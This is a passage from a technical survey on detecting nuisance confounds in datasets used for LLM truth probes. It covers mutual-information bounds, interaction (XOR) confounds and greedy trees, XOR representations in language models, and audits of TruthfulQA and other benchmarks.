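2ε ≤ H(Y|N) ≤ H₂(ε)

Sason and Verdú (2017) list both bounds on H(Y|N) in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*. The upper bound is Fano's inequality for two classes, and they credit the lower bound to Hellman and Raviv, among others. For a balanced label, the information is therefore between 1 − H₂(ε) and 1 − 2ε bits.

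| Accuracy | Information is at least | Information is at most, if no classifier could do better |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 0.107 bits | 0.38 bits |
| 75% | 0.189 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.80 bits |

The condition in the last column matters because a real classifier makes at least as many errors as the best possible one. The minimum still holds when ε is the real classifier's observed error, but the maximum may not. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) also notes this asymmetry. An accuracy of 69% therefore guarantees about a tenth of a bit but does not rule out any higher value.

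Two invented datasets illustrate the extremes. In the first, the nuisances make one label 69% likely for every item, so the best accuracy is 69% and the information is 0.107 bits. In the second, the nuisances determine the label of 38% of the items and carry no information about the rest. The best accuracy is again 69% (38% plus half of 62%), but the information is 0.38 bits. The second dataset is easier to repair, because removing the 38% removes the confound. The log loss of a well-calibrated classifier can distinguish the two datasets even though their best accuracy is the same.

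Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If a classifier labels 138 of 200 independent items correctly, a 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 63% to 75%. The guaranteed information then ranges from roughly 0.05 to 0.2 bits. For an unbalanced label, H(Y) replaces the 1 in these formulas.

### Two options or four

With three classes, a single column can carry a lot of information and still leave many errors. In the reasoning-mode dataset of Sahoo and colleagues, the abductive questions have two answer options, while the deductive and inductive ones have four. There are 250 of each kind, so the label has an entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Two options identify a question as abductive and leave no uncertainty. Four options, which two thirds of the questions have, leave an even choice between deductive and inductive, or 1 bit. So

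H(Y|N) = ⅓ · 0 + ⅔ · 1 = 0.667 bits
I(Y;N) = 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits

The best classifier gets every abductive question right and half of the others, which makes 66.7%.

Sahoo and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the option count alone and report an accuracy of 33.3%. They observe that this equals the share of abductive questions and conclude that the column is "trivially exploitable". They are right about the column, but their score doesn't show it, because guessing also achieves 33.3% with three balanced classes. At an error rate of two thirds, Fano's inequality for three classes, H(Y|N) ≤ H₂(ε) + ε log₂ 2, gives a lower bound of 0 bits on the label information. Someone who knew only the score would therefore conclude that the column might be harmless, although it carries 0.918 bits.

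They do not explain the shortfall. Logistic regression is flexible enough for this column, since it only has to learn that fewer options mean "abductive". The problem is probably in the fit, the data entry or the evaluation. The classifier may have predicted the same class for every question, as it would if the column had accidentally contained a single value. The leave-one-out bias from the previous section could also be the cause. It would make a classifier that picks the more common class wrong on every four-option question and right only on the abductive third, which gives exactly 33.3%. However, Sahoo and colleagues describe stratified five-fold cross-validation for their probes, which would not have this effect.

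Whatever the cause, the classifier under-fitted in the sense that matters for an audit, because it extracted less information about the label than the column contains. When a column has only a few values, we can check for this by counting the items with the most common label for each value, adding up these counts and dividing by the total number of items. Here that gives (250 + 250)/750, or 66.7%. If a classifier scores far below this on a column with two values that each have many items, it isn't working, and its scores on the full table shouldn't be trusted either.

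### Counting, neighbours and neural bounds

The option count needs no classifier at all, because one can put the observed proportions straight into the formula for I(Y;N). This counting estimator errs in the opposite direction from log loss. Even if the nuisances are unrelated to the label, the label shares will differ a little from cell to cell by chance, and the formula treats these differences as information. To first order, the upward bias is

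(number of cells − 1) × (number of labels − 1) / (2m ln 2) bits

for m items. With 50 cells, a binary label and 1,000 items, this is 49/1,386, or about 0.035 bits. With 200 items it is 0.18 bits, about as much as the real information in the length example.

Subtracting the bias works when most cells contain many items. But twelve yes/no columns define 4,096 possible cells, and exact character counts make almost every row unique. If every item has its own cell, the estimator returns the full entropy of the label regardless of the data, for the same reason that an identifier column classifies its training set perfectly.

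Nearest-neighbour estimators use distances between items instead of dividing the data into cells. A typical one measures the distance from each item to its third-nearest neighbour with the same label, then counts how many items of either label lie within that distance. In a balanced dataset, the count is about six if the nuisances are uninformative and three if they separate the labels. The estimator averages over these counts and converts the result to bits. Versions for mixed data handle yes/no columns, where many items lie at distance zero, by counting all the ties.

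This method suits a table with two or three numerical columns. With more columns, the result increasingly depends on arbitrary choices of scale, such as how large a difference in word count should equal a missing full stop, and useless columns add noise to every distance. Trees need no common scale and can ignore a useless column. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, also note that non-parametric estimators of this kind do not scale to high dimensions.

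A third family trains a neural network to maximise a lower bound on the information. The best-known example, MINE, uses the bound

I ≥ E_joint[f] − ln E_shuffled[exp(f)]

in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The network f scores pairs of nuisances and labels. The first average is over real pairs and the second over pairs with the labels shuffled. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, explain why the second average is a problem: a few extremely rare pairs can dominate an average of exponentials, and a sample may well contain none of them. They found an error in the proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. They also proved a limit for every method. A lower bound that holds with 99% confidence for any distribution will, with a probability of at least 96%, not exceed 2 ln m + 5 nats when computed from m ≥ 50 samples.

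For 1,000 items this limit is 18.8 nats, or 27 bits. That is a serious obstacle when the true information is hundreds of bits, as it can be between two images. But nuisances can't carry more information about a label than the label's entropy, which is at most 1 bit for a binary label. This ceiling also makes two related results less of a concern. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states that a high-confidence lower bound requires exp(I) samples, which is two samples for 1 bit. Song and Ermon (2020) show in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* that the variance of estimators like MINE can grow exponentially with the true information, but this matters little when the information is at most 1 bit. Estimates from small samples can still be too imprecise, since an error of 0.05 bits is negligible next to 100 bits but could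 hide a real confound in a probing dataset.

There is still little reason to use MINE for a nuisance table, since H(Y) − L(q) is already a lower bound and needs no average of exponentials. McAllester and Stratos recommend a similar estimator, the difference between two entropies, each estimated by a fitted model's log loss. They point out that this difference is not guaranteed to be a lower or an upper bound, because both log losses overestimate the entropies. A dataset that is balanced by design avoids this problem, since H(Y) is then exactly 1 bit. For other datasets, estimating the label shares from 160 training items inflates the first term by only about 0.005 bits.

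### Usable information

Mutual information sets no limit on the work needed to extract it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the sender's plans although nobody without the key can use it. They define a version that depends on who is predicting. Let V be a family of models, such as all logistic regressions on the table. Then

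H_V(Y|N) = the lowest expected log loss of any model in V that sees the nuisances
H_V(Y) = the lowest expected log loss of any model in V that does not
I_V(N→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|N)

This is the usable information, which equals mutual information if V contains every possible model. The family V must allow a model to ignore its input, so that usable information is never negative.

Suppose half the items in a dataset are of medium length and true, a quarter are short and false, and a quarter are long and false. Length determines the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But if the short and long items are equally far from the medium ones, the usable information for logistic regression on length is 0, because any slope that helps with the short items hurts equally with the long ones. A tree with two splits can use the whole bit, and so can logistic regression if the researcher adds a column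 for the distance from the median length. Processing the data can therefore increase usable information, although it can never increase mutual information.

This example also shows why a flexible nuisance-only classifier is a fair comparison even though most probes are linear. A linear probe takes in activations that the network has already processed. If some direction in those activations encodes distance from the usual length, the probe can use it, even though no linear model of the raw word count could. The nuisance-only classifier has to be flexible to allow for the processing that the network may have done.

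*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows that held-out log loss estimates usable information for activations too, so a probe and a nuisance-only classifier can be scored in the same unit. Subtracting one score from the other does not give the conditional information, which requires a model that takes both activations and nuisance metadata as input. The paper also illustrates why mutual information is the wrong target here. A code that assigns each distinct sentence its own integer has the same mutual information with any label as BERT's activations do, yet it is useless to a probe.

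For boosted trees with a given depth and number of trees, then, the expected held-out estimate satisfies

H(Y) − L(q) ≤ I_V(N→Y) ≤ I(Y;N)

The first gap exists because a finite training set rarely yields the best model in the family. The second exists because even the best model may not match the true probabilities.

Xu and colleagues prove that usable information, unlike mutual information, comes with a guarantee on its estimation error, but the guarantee is too loose to help for a table of ordinary size. It applies to the best fit on the data at hand. The error bound is the sum of a term for the complexity of the family and a sampling term, 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/m), where B limits the size of any log probability and m is the number of items. With probabilities clipped to between 0.01 and 0.99, 1,000 items and 90% confidence (δ = 0.05), the sampling term alone is 0.71 nats, or 1.03 bits, which is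 more than a binary label can contain. The theorem is still a reason to prefer simple families, but the error bars have to come from the permutation null and the bootstrap.

### When accuracy hides the signal

Accuracy can stay near the majority rate even when the features predict the label fairly well. In *The Communication Bottleneck*, Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) had one language model turn an arithmetic expression into a word problem and another recover the expression from it. They trained boosted trees to predict whether the second model would succeed, from features such as the sizes of the two models and the depth of the expression. This task has the same form as predicting a label from a table of nuisances, though the dataset isn't a probing dataset. On held-out data the trees were right 88.1% of the time, compared with 87.8% for always predicting failure, but their AUC was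 0.812.

Accuracy depends only on whether each predicted probability falls on the correct side of 0.5. When 12% of items are positive, features can make an item several times more likely to be positive and still leave its probability below 0.5. Suppose 1,000 items come equally from two sources, with 10 positives in the first source and 110 in the second. The chance of a positive is then 2% in the first source and 22% in the second. The most accurate classifier still predicts "negative" for every item and scores 88%, the same as without the source. But ranking items by source gives an AUC of 0.74, and the source provides 0.079 bits of information about the label, or 15% of the label's 0.529 bits of entropy.

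The accuracy bound has the same limitation. For the trees of Suau and colleagues, H(Y) − H₂(ε) is 0.535 − 0.526, so the reported accuracy guarantees less than 0.01 bits of label information. They acknowledge that the gain over the majority rate is modest, and rightly cite the AUC as evidence of signal. But if they divided the cases at random, the same models and expressions appear in both the training and test sets, and the AUC is weak evidence of signal for new ones.

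An audit of an unbalanced dataset should therefore report both AUC and the bits as a share of H(Y). The share is useful because the same number of bits accounts for more of the label when H(Y) is smaller. In this example, 0.079 bits is 15% of H(Y), but it would be only 8% if the labels were balanced.

### Why a low score cannot clear a dataset

Suppose a careful audit finds 0.01 bits and an AUC of 0.52. H(Y) − L(q) is only a lower bound on the information, so the true amount could be as high as the full entropy of the label. A low score is evidence of a clean dataset only under additional assumptions about the table, the learner and the sample.

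The metadata table may omit a nuisance that predicts the label. If the recorded nuisances carry 0.01 bits about a balanced label, 0.99 bits remain, and a single unrecorded detail could account for all of them. Shuffling labels would not reveal that detail, because it tests only the columns in the table. It is better to look for missing columns by tracing how each class was collected and by reading a few dozen items from each class with the labels hidden, to see whether one can guess the labels from the layout.

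The learner may miss a pattern that the table contains, as the logistic regression on option counts did. One check is to plant a confound of known strength by adding a column that copies the label but flips 35% of the values at random, and then to rerun the whole procedure. This column carries 0.066 bits about a balanced label. If the score doesn't rise clearly above the null, the audit could not have detected a real confound of that size. The check covers only the kind of pattern one plants, though, and a single informative column is the easiest kind to find.

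Finally, there may be too few items. With 100 true and 100 false statements, all independent, shuffled labels give AUCs with a standard deviation of about 0.041, so a score has to exceed 0.567 to be significant at the 5% level. If a classifier's real AUC is 0.567, an audit would miss it about half the time. With 2,000 items the threshold drops to 0.521. With 200 items, the trees also have only 160 to learn from, so their real AUC may be well below what the nuisances allow. Adding columns to catch unrecorded details makes this worse, because each one gives the trees more noise to fit.

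## Confounds that appear only in combination

Suppose a researcher pools two question-answering datasets. In source A the correct answers tend to be long, because experts wrote them out in full. In source B the wrong answers tend to be long, because a language model padded them. The researcher selects 400 items, with equal numbers from each source and of each length.

| Source | Length | Positive | Negative |
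|---|---|---|---|
| A | long | 80 | 20 |
| A | short | 20 | 80 |
| B | long | 20 | 80 |
| B | short | 80 | 20 |

Each source has 100 positive and 100 negative items, and so does each length. Source or length alone therefore gives 50% accuracy and no information about the label. Someone who knows both can answer "positive" for long items from A and short items from B, and "negative" for the rest, and be right for 320 of the 400 items (80%). Knowing both reduces the label's entropy from 1 bit to 0.722, so source and length together provide 0.278 bits of information about it. For those 320 items, the label is the exclusive or (XOR) of "long" and "from source B", meaning it is positive when exactly one of the two holds.

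An additive model gives each item the score F = b + s(source) + t(length). When every F is 0, the errors p − y sum to zero within each source and within each length, so no small change to s or t lowers the log loss. Because the loss is convex, this is the best additive fit, and logistic regression on the two columns predicts 0.5 for every item. No other additive score ranks the items better. In any additive model, the scores of the two mostly positive cells have the same sum as those of the two mostly negative cells, so one pair has the highest and lowest scores, the other pair falls between them, and the AUC is exactly 0.5.

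Accuracy is less reliable here because the rule "positive only if long and from A" can also be written as an additive score with a suitable cut-off, and it is right on 260 of the 400 items (65%). Logistic regression would not produce this rule, but a linear classifier tuned for accuracy might. Without the 20% of exceptions, the rule would be right on 75% of items.

Matching the lengths of the two classes, as Devbunova did for evaluation prompts and chats, changes nothing here because each class already contains 100 long and 100 short items. Matching length within each source works, but it leaves only 20 positive and 20 negative items per cell, so the researcher has to discard 240 of the 400 items.

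### Combinations in real datasets

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) makes the same point about words, using a small sentiment dataset in which every word is equally common in both classes, yet a model can classify the training set perfectly from pairs of words. Word pairs should partly predict sentiment, since "not good" means something different from "good", but there is no such reason for source and length to predict the label.

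Real examples come from visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (2021) turned each training example into a list of the words in its question and the objects in its image, then searched for sets of words and objects that predict the answer. According to a survey, *Robust Visual Question Answering* (2023), one such set consists of the word "doing" in the question and a man, a surfboard and a hand in the image. The survey reports that 90% of the bias in the resulting test set involves both question and image, so methods that correct only for the wording of questions may miss most of it.

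Some of these shortcuts may not be interaction confounds. A surfboard probably makes some answers more likely whatever the question. A rule that mentions several variables may reflect only their separate effects (*Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre*, 2017).

### How greedy trees miss the pair

Boosted trees of depth two can represent the confound, but they may not find it. Four of five folds contain 320 items, with 64 of one label and 16 of the other in each cell. A first split on length or on source leaves equal numbers of both labels on each side, so its gain is 0. Yet once the tree has split on length, splitting the long items by source gives G = −24 and +24 with H = 20 on each side. With λ = 1 the gain is

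½ [24²/21 + 24²/21 − 0] = 27.4

The first split looks worthless, although the second is extremely useful. A tree that requires a minimum gain stops before the first split and predicts 0.5 for every item. The audit's AUC is then 0.5, which wrongly suggests that the metadata can't predict the labels.

Without a threshold, the outcome depends on the other columns. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) shows that on XOR data with two numerical columns, a greedy tree makes its first split at an arbitrary point and its second in the right place. If the first split on word count is at a poor point, two levels are not enough to separate the cells. Noise columns make this worse because they usually have a small positive gain by chance. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) includes a theorem in which the greedy root split uses a noise column instead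 of either column of the XOR pair. In the experiments of *Learning Decision Trees as Amortized Structure Inference* (2025), the test accuracy of random forests on a hidden XOR dropped significantly as the number of continuous noise columns grew. Trees can also split on columns with real effects instead of the pair. *Uncovering Feature Interdependencies in High-Noise Environments with Stepwise Lookahead Decision Forests* (2020) argues that a forest may contain hardly any trees that split on an XOR pair if other columns have any explanatory power.

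Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, worked out when greedy trees miss such combinations, for independent, balanced yes/no columns. They code the columns as −1 and +1 and write the target as a sum of single columns and products of columns. Greedy trees can learn the target efficiently, except when the coefficients are unlucky, if the terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new column. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ meets this condition, because x₃ is the only new column in the last term. XOR, which is x₁x₂, does not, because it introduces two columns at once. Each column is undetectable until the tree has split on the other. Tan and colleagues call this a marginal signal bottleneck. The number of items a greedy tree needs then grows exponentially with the number of columns, whereas a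 search for the best tree overall needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of columns. They extend the exponential lower bound to random forests.

A greedy tree can struggle to find a combined confound even when the individual columns are not exactly balanced. To learn αx₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, it needs at least on the order of 1/α² items, so halving the separate effect of x₁ quadruples the requirement. Balancing a probing dataset one column at a time makes this problem worse, because it removes the separate effects that a tree would use to find the combination.

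The theorem is about tables with very many columns, though, and a nuisance table may have a dozen. If the first split were random, one depth-two tree in six would split on source or length and then find the other, and the chance that 30 trees in a row all missed would be 0.4%. This figure is optimistic because real first splits are not random. A continuous column has far more possible thresholds than a yes/no column, so it is more likely to give the best split by chance. Boosting will often find an interaction in a small table, but an audit shouldn't depend on that.

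### Making the pair visible to the classifier

The simplest remedy is to add a column containing the product of source and length before fitting. If A and long are coded as +1 and B and short as −1, the product is +1 in the two mostly positive cells and −1 in the other two. One split on this column separates the two pairs of cells, with a gain of 56.2 on the same 320 items. Logistic regression can use the column too. With 0/1 coding, the product marks only one cell, so logistic regression needs the original columns as well. A word count has to be centred or cut into bands before it is multiplied.

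Setting γ to 0 helps, but libraries differ in whether they allow a split whose gain is exactly zero. Growing the whole tree and then pruning from the leaves is safer than stopping early, because the lower splits have a gain of 27.4 and pruning keeps them.

Fitting a separate classifier within each source also solves the problem. Long examples tend to be positive in source A and negative in source B, and each classifier reaches 80% accuracy. *Breiman meets Bellman* does the equivalent by forcing the first split of a greedy tree. Separate fits capture every interaction with source, including those nobody thought to specify, but they can still miss an XOR of two other columns.

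A more general option is lookahead. One algorithm in *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) picks the first split by checking how well a greedy tree would do after it. The paper proves that on some datasets this method approaches 100% accuracy, while a purely greedy tree of the same depth stays near 50%. For small tables, one can try every shallow tree. *Learning Decision Trees as Amortized Structure Inference* counts only 8,000 distinct depth-two trees for 20 yes/no columns.

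The researcher can test the chosen remedy by planting an interaction instead of a single informative column. To do this, they add a random yes/no column R₁ and a second column R₂ equal to R₁ XOR the label, with 20% of R₂'s values flipped. If the label is balanced, neither column predicts it alone, but together they provide 0.278 bits of information about the label, the same amount as source and length.

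### Tests for interaction

A high joint score doesn't show whether the columns act separately or in combination. The difference matters for repairing the dataset, because an interaction calls for balancing each combination of column values rather than each column. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) defines an interaction as when the effect of changing one variable depends on the value of another. In the example, going from short to long raises the chance of a positive label by 60 percentage points in source A and lowers it by 60 in source B.

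The easiest test compares two boosted models. A tree of depth one splits on a single column, so a sum of such trees is additive, however many there are. The contribution of interactions is

Δ = L(depth one) − L(deeper)

where L is held-out log loss in bits. For the two-source dataset the expected value is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits, assuming that the deeper trees find the pair. Estimating four cell probabilities from 320 items costs about 0.009 bits, so a researcher would typically measure something close to 0.27. Both models need enough trees, because an additive model that stopped too early would make Δ too large. Friedman and Popescu made a similar comparison on artificial data with 100 columns, eight of them relevant. The relative error was 0.69 for a linear model, 0.61 for an additive one and 0.49 with interactions.

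Friedman and Popescu build a null for Δ by fitting an additive model, drawing artificial labels from its predicted probabilities and repeating the full analysis on them. The artificial datasets keep the columns and their separate effects but contain no interactions, so they show how large Δ gets by chance. Shuffled labels are the wrong null because they destroy the separate effects along with the interaction.

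Their H-statistic measures interaction inside a fitted model. Let F_j(x_j) be the model's average score when column j is set to x_j in every row and the other columns keep their actual values. Let F_jk be the same for two columns, and subtract the mean from each function. Then

H²_jk = Σ [F_jk − F_j − F_k]² / Σ F_jk²

summed over the items. A model with the right probabilities has F = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the mostly positive cells and −1.39 in the others. Averaged over lengths, each source gets 0, and averaged over sources, so does each length. So F_j and F_k vanish and H² is 1, its value for a pure interaction.

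H² can be close to 1 for a tiny interaction if the separate effects are even smaller. When the size of the effect matters, Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variation of the full model instead. Strongly correlated columns can also produce interactions in the model that the data do not contain. For an audit, the worst limitation is that H depends on what the model has learned. If the trees made no splits, F is constant and H² is 0/0.

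Additive models with chosen pairs avoid that problem. They have the form

F = b + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

where the second sum covers only a few selected pairs. The usual procedure fits the single-column terms first, measures how much each possible pair would reduce the remaining loss, and adds the best ones. In the example the single terms are 0 and the pair term is ±1.39. Since the procedure looks at both columns at once, exact balance is no obstacle, and a dozen columns have only 66 pairs. The choice of pairs belongs inside the training folds.

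Interaction information needs no model of F:

I(Y;S,L) − I(Y;S) − I(Y;L)

With S for source and L for length, the interaction information is 0.278 − 0 − 0 = 0.278 bits. It is negative for two columns that duplicate each other, such as word count and character count. A positive value does not necessarily mean an interaction in the sense of the other tests. Suppose two independent yes/no columns make the label 90% likely when both are "yes", 50% when only one is, and 10% when neither is. The log odds are exactly additive, yet the interaction information is 0.028 bits. Interaction information is therefore best used to describe how the information divides, and Δ to detect interactions.

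### How many items a combination needs

If a cell contains n items and both labels are equally likely, the number of positives follows a binomial distribution. Ten items are too few to detect an 80/20 split reliably. At least 9 must share a label for the result to be significant at the 5% level, which happens less than 40% of the time when the true share is 80%. With 20 items, 15 sharing a label is significant, and the chance of detection rises to 80%. Detecting a 60/40 split that reliably takes roughly 200 items per cell.

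Full crossing quickly requires too many items. Twenty sources and five length bands make 100 cells, or 2,000 items at 20 per cell, and each further yes/no column doubles both numbers. Fitting within each source can also leave too few items, since a source with fewer than 20 training items cannot be split if each leaf must contain at least ten.

Searching for pairs requires far fewer items, because a product column pools its cells. For a single pair chosen in advance, 20 items, five per cell, would be enough to detect the 80/20 pattern with 80% probability. Testing all 66 pairs of a dozen yes/no columns, with the significance threshold divided by 66, takes only about 45 items. Weaker interactions and combinations of three or more columns need many more. So with a few hundred items, it is sensible to test all pairs but cross columns only when there is a reason to, such as a source whose wrong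 answers came from a different writer.

### Whether a linear probe could use the pair

The nuisance-only classifier combines source and length itself, but a linear probe cannot. If the activations contained only a source component and a length component, the probe's score would be additive and its AUC on this dataset would be 0.5. To exploit the confound, the probe needs activations of the form

**a** = s**v**₁ + l**v**₂ + sl**v**₃ + …

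where s and l are the ±1 codes for source and length, and **v**₃ is a direction for their product. The network would have to compute that product.

Marks, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, expected networks to represent XORs only when they are useful. Rohin Shah had suggested in a discussion that models may represent them even without an obvious use, and Marks ran experiments to prove him wrong. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the results supported Shah instead. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of the city statements and their negations and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B then predicted, almost perfectly, whether a statement contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not". Probes also detected the XOR in random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". When Marks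 shuffled the network's weights, the probes could still detect the individual words, but on the XOR they did no better than the 75% that an additive rule can reach. Chance structure in a high-dimensional network is therefore not enough to explain the result.

Commenters had mixed success with other models. One tested the XOR of the name and the sentiment of Amazon reviews on an unnamed internal model, and got over 90% on each feature but at most 75% on the XOR, though they had low confidence in the result. Another reported that Pythia-70m, a very small model, exceeded 75% only in its last layer at one point in training. A network also cannot linearly represent every XOR of many features. A proof in the thread implies that n features would need at least 2^(n/2) dimensions, so LLaMA-2-13B, which has 5,120 dimensions, could represent all the XORs of at most 24 features, though it has plenty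 of room for the XORs of pairs.

Several commenters proposed that XORs are by-products. If the network computes one feature slightly differently when another is present, that difference encodes the product of the two features. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) gives a concrete mechanism. A small network trained to compute the AND of many pairs of inputs learned neurons with a positive or negative weight on each input. Some respond to the first input without the second, and others to the second without the first. Adding the two groups, with a correction from neurons that are active only when both inputs are off, gives XOR, although nobody trained the network to compute it. By the paper's idealised truth table, reading out XOR requires weights about twice as large as reading out a single input. A regularised probe penalises large weights, so it would favour a single feature over an XOR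 that predicted the label equally well.

The disagreement between Marks and Shah also depended on the strength of the XOR component. Marks worried that researchers could never balance a dataset for every possible combination of unwanted features. Shah expected the XOR directions to be too weak to matter much. If they were as strong as the basic feature directions, a truth probe trained only on "Alice:" statements should fall to 50% accuracy on "Bob:" statements, because truth and truth XOR name cannot be distinguished when the name never changes. The probe transferred well, which favours Shah's view, although transfer from plain to negated statements was worse.

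Negating a statement reverses its truth, so a statement's truth, whether it is negated, and the truth of the original statement are each the XOR of the other two. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found three orthogonal directions in Llama-2 for these three properties. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes the same structure with a general truth direction and a second one that reverses under negation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) computes these two directions as the sum and the difference of the truth directions for plain and negated statements. The difference is the counterpart of **v**₃, with truth and negation in place of source and length.

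How well a probe generalises to negated statements also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain statements got an AUC close to 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers they generalised well. However, combining negation with truth is obviously useful to a language model, so these results are only weak evidence about source and length.

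A researcher can test for the suspected combination directly by training a probe to separate long A and short B items from the other two cells. The test needs the 160 items with equal numbers of both labels in every cell, because the combination agrees with the label 80% of the time on the full dataset, and a probe that detected only truth would seem to detect the combination as well. AUC is the right score because additive information can produce 75% accuracy on this task but leaves the AUC at 0.5. With so few items and thousands of dimensions, an AUC near 0.5 would be weak evidence that the combination is absent, and it would be worth collecting more items from each cell before relying on that result.

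## Audits of published datasets

Five research groups have audited published datasets with classifiers whose inputs exclude the property under study. Of these datasets, only TruthfulQA is a common source of labels for truth probes. Researchers use the others to test vision models, diagnose brain tumours, detect machine-written text and work out what a model was trained on. But the classes in all these datasets were assembled in much the same ways as those in probing datasets, so the audits show which shortcuts to expect and how much a score can depend on how the items are split.

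### Negation in TruthfulQA

Namjoo and colleagues audited the version of TruthfulQA with one correct and one incorrect answer per question. Their classifier uses only six columns, all computed from the answer.

| Column | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | AUC without this column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of negation words | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.641 |
| Opens with a negation | 25% | 6% | 0.714 |
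| Hedges per word ("probably", "usually") | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.707 |
| Word count | 9.4 | 8.6 | 0.709 |
| Mean word length | not given | not given | 0.690 |
| Distinct words divided by all words | not given | not given | 0.718 |

A logistic regression on all six columns had an accuracy of 0.689 and an AUC of 0.715 in five-fold cross-validation, with both answers to a question kept in the same fold.

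The drop-one tests showed that negation supplies most of the signal, and three words account for nearly all of it. "No" occurs in 195 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, "not" in 96 correct and 38 incorrect, and "nothing" in 61 correct and no incorrect. Removing "no" from the list of 14 negation words lowers the AUC to 0.660, while adding 13 others, such as "without" and "rarely", barely changes it.

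This cue results from TruthfulQA's focus on common misconceptions, which often makes the correct answer a denial. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that negation may be appropriate there. The cue is still a confound for a truth probe, because a probe that detected only denials would do well on these pairs and badly on a dataset where half of the true statements are affirmative. The cue is also harder to remove than a formatting difference, because deleting "not" from a sentence usually changes whether the sentence is true.

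### The same six columns on 13 other benchmarks

Only two of the other benchmarks, HaluEval QA (AUC 0.973) and MedHallu (AUC 0.821), scored higher than TruthfulQA. In both, a language model wrote the false answers. The shortcut on HaluEval QA is almost entirely length, and the AUC drops to 0.544 without word count, mean word length and the share of distinct words. A later benchmark, HaluBench, has the same problem because it took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA. The six columns give an AUC of 0.971 on those examples.

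The remaining eleven AUCs range from 0.641 for MultiNLI, a textual-entailment dataset, to 0.509 for PIQA and 0.500 for RTE. Namjoo and colleagues kept each HaluEval QA pair within a single fold. BoolQ consists of single yes/no questions, so they used ordinary folds with the same class proportions and gave the classifier only the question text. Dropping the length columns lowered BoolQ's AUC from 0.525 to 0.500 but slightly raised its accuracy, from 0.618 to 0.621, which illustrates why they rely on AUC.

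Namjoo and colleagues caution that they designed the columns with TruthfulQA in mind and that the word lists cover only English. The ranking of benchmarks therefore reflects only these six columns.

### Cleaning TruthfulQA with Audit-Prune

To repair TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues remove the pairs that contribute most to the shortcut. Their algorithm, Audit-Prune, gives each pair *i* a score

b_i = Σ |β_f| · |d_if|

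where β_f is the weight of column *f* in the logistic regression and d_if is the correct answer's value minus the incorrect answer's, in standard deviations. The sum covers only those columns where the pair's difference has the same sign as the average difference across the dataset.

Suppose the weights are 0.6 for negation and 0.2 for word count, and correct answers have more of both on average. In one pair, the correct answer has more negation by 1.8 standard deviations but is shorter by 0.5. Word count adds nothing because the correct answer is shorter, so the score is 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08. In another pair, both differences are reversed, so only word count contributes and the score is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The algorithm removes the first pair, which supports the negation shortcut, and keeps the second, which contradicts it. The cleaned dataset still contains negations, but they are less strongly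 associated with correct answers.

The full procedure is:

1. Score all pairs and remove the one with the highest score.
2. Recompute the standard deviations and average differences, refit the regression and cross-validate again.
3. Repeat until the AUC is at or below a chosen limit.
4. Go through the removed pairs and restore each one that does not push the AUC back over the limit, until a whole pass restores none.

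With a limit of 0.53, step 4 restores 89 pairs, and the final dataset has 476 of the original 790 pairs and an AUC of 0.528. Refitting after every removal is essential. When Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs once and removed them in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.583. They also tried AFLite, an older filter that discards the examples that classifiers on sentence embeddings predict most easily. At 476 pairs, the AUC was 0.603 with AFLite and 0.715 with random removal.

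The final AUC is probably a little optimistic, because the algorithm used the same cross-validation to choose which pairs to keep. Namjoo and colleagues label it a post-selection estimate. Even so, its 95% interval is 0.503 to 0.557 and its permutation p-value is 0.048, so a trace of the shortcut is still detectable.

The algorithm also does not find the largest acceptable subset. It kept 536 pairs with a limit of 0.56 but only 497 with the looser limit of 0.57, although any subset that satisfies the stricter limit also satisfies the looser one. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that the search is greedy and may miss better solutions.

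Removing pairs to clean the dataset changes what it covers. Only 1 of 10 pairs about politics remains, and only 6 of 22 about superstitions, presumably because "nothing happens" is the correct answer to so many superstition questions. All 11 pairs in one category of questions about location remain. To check whether the smaller dataset still measures the same thing, Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 language models by their accuracy on it. The rank correlation with the full dataset is 0.915, compared with an average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size. About 8% of the random subsets had a lower correlation, so the difference could be due to chance. A somewhat different ranking would also not be a defect if some models had benefited more from the shortcut than others.

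### What grouping by scene removes from VSI-Bench

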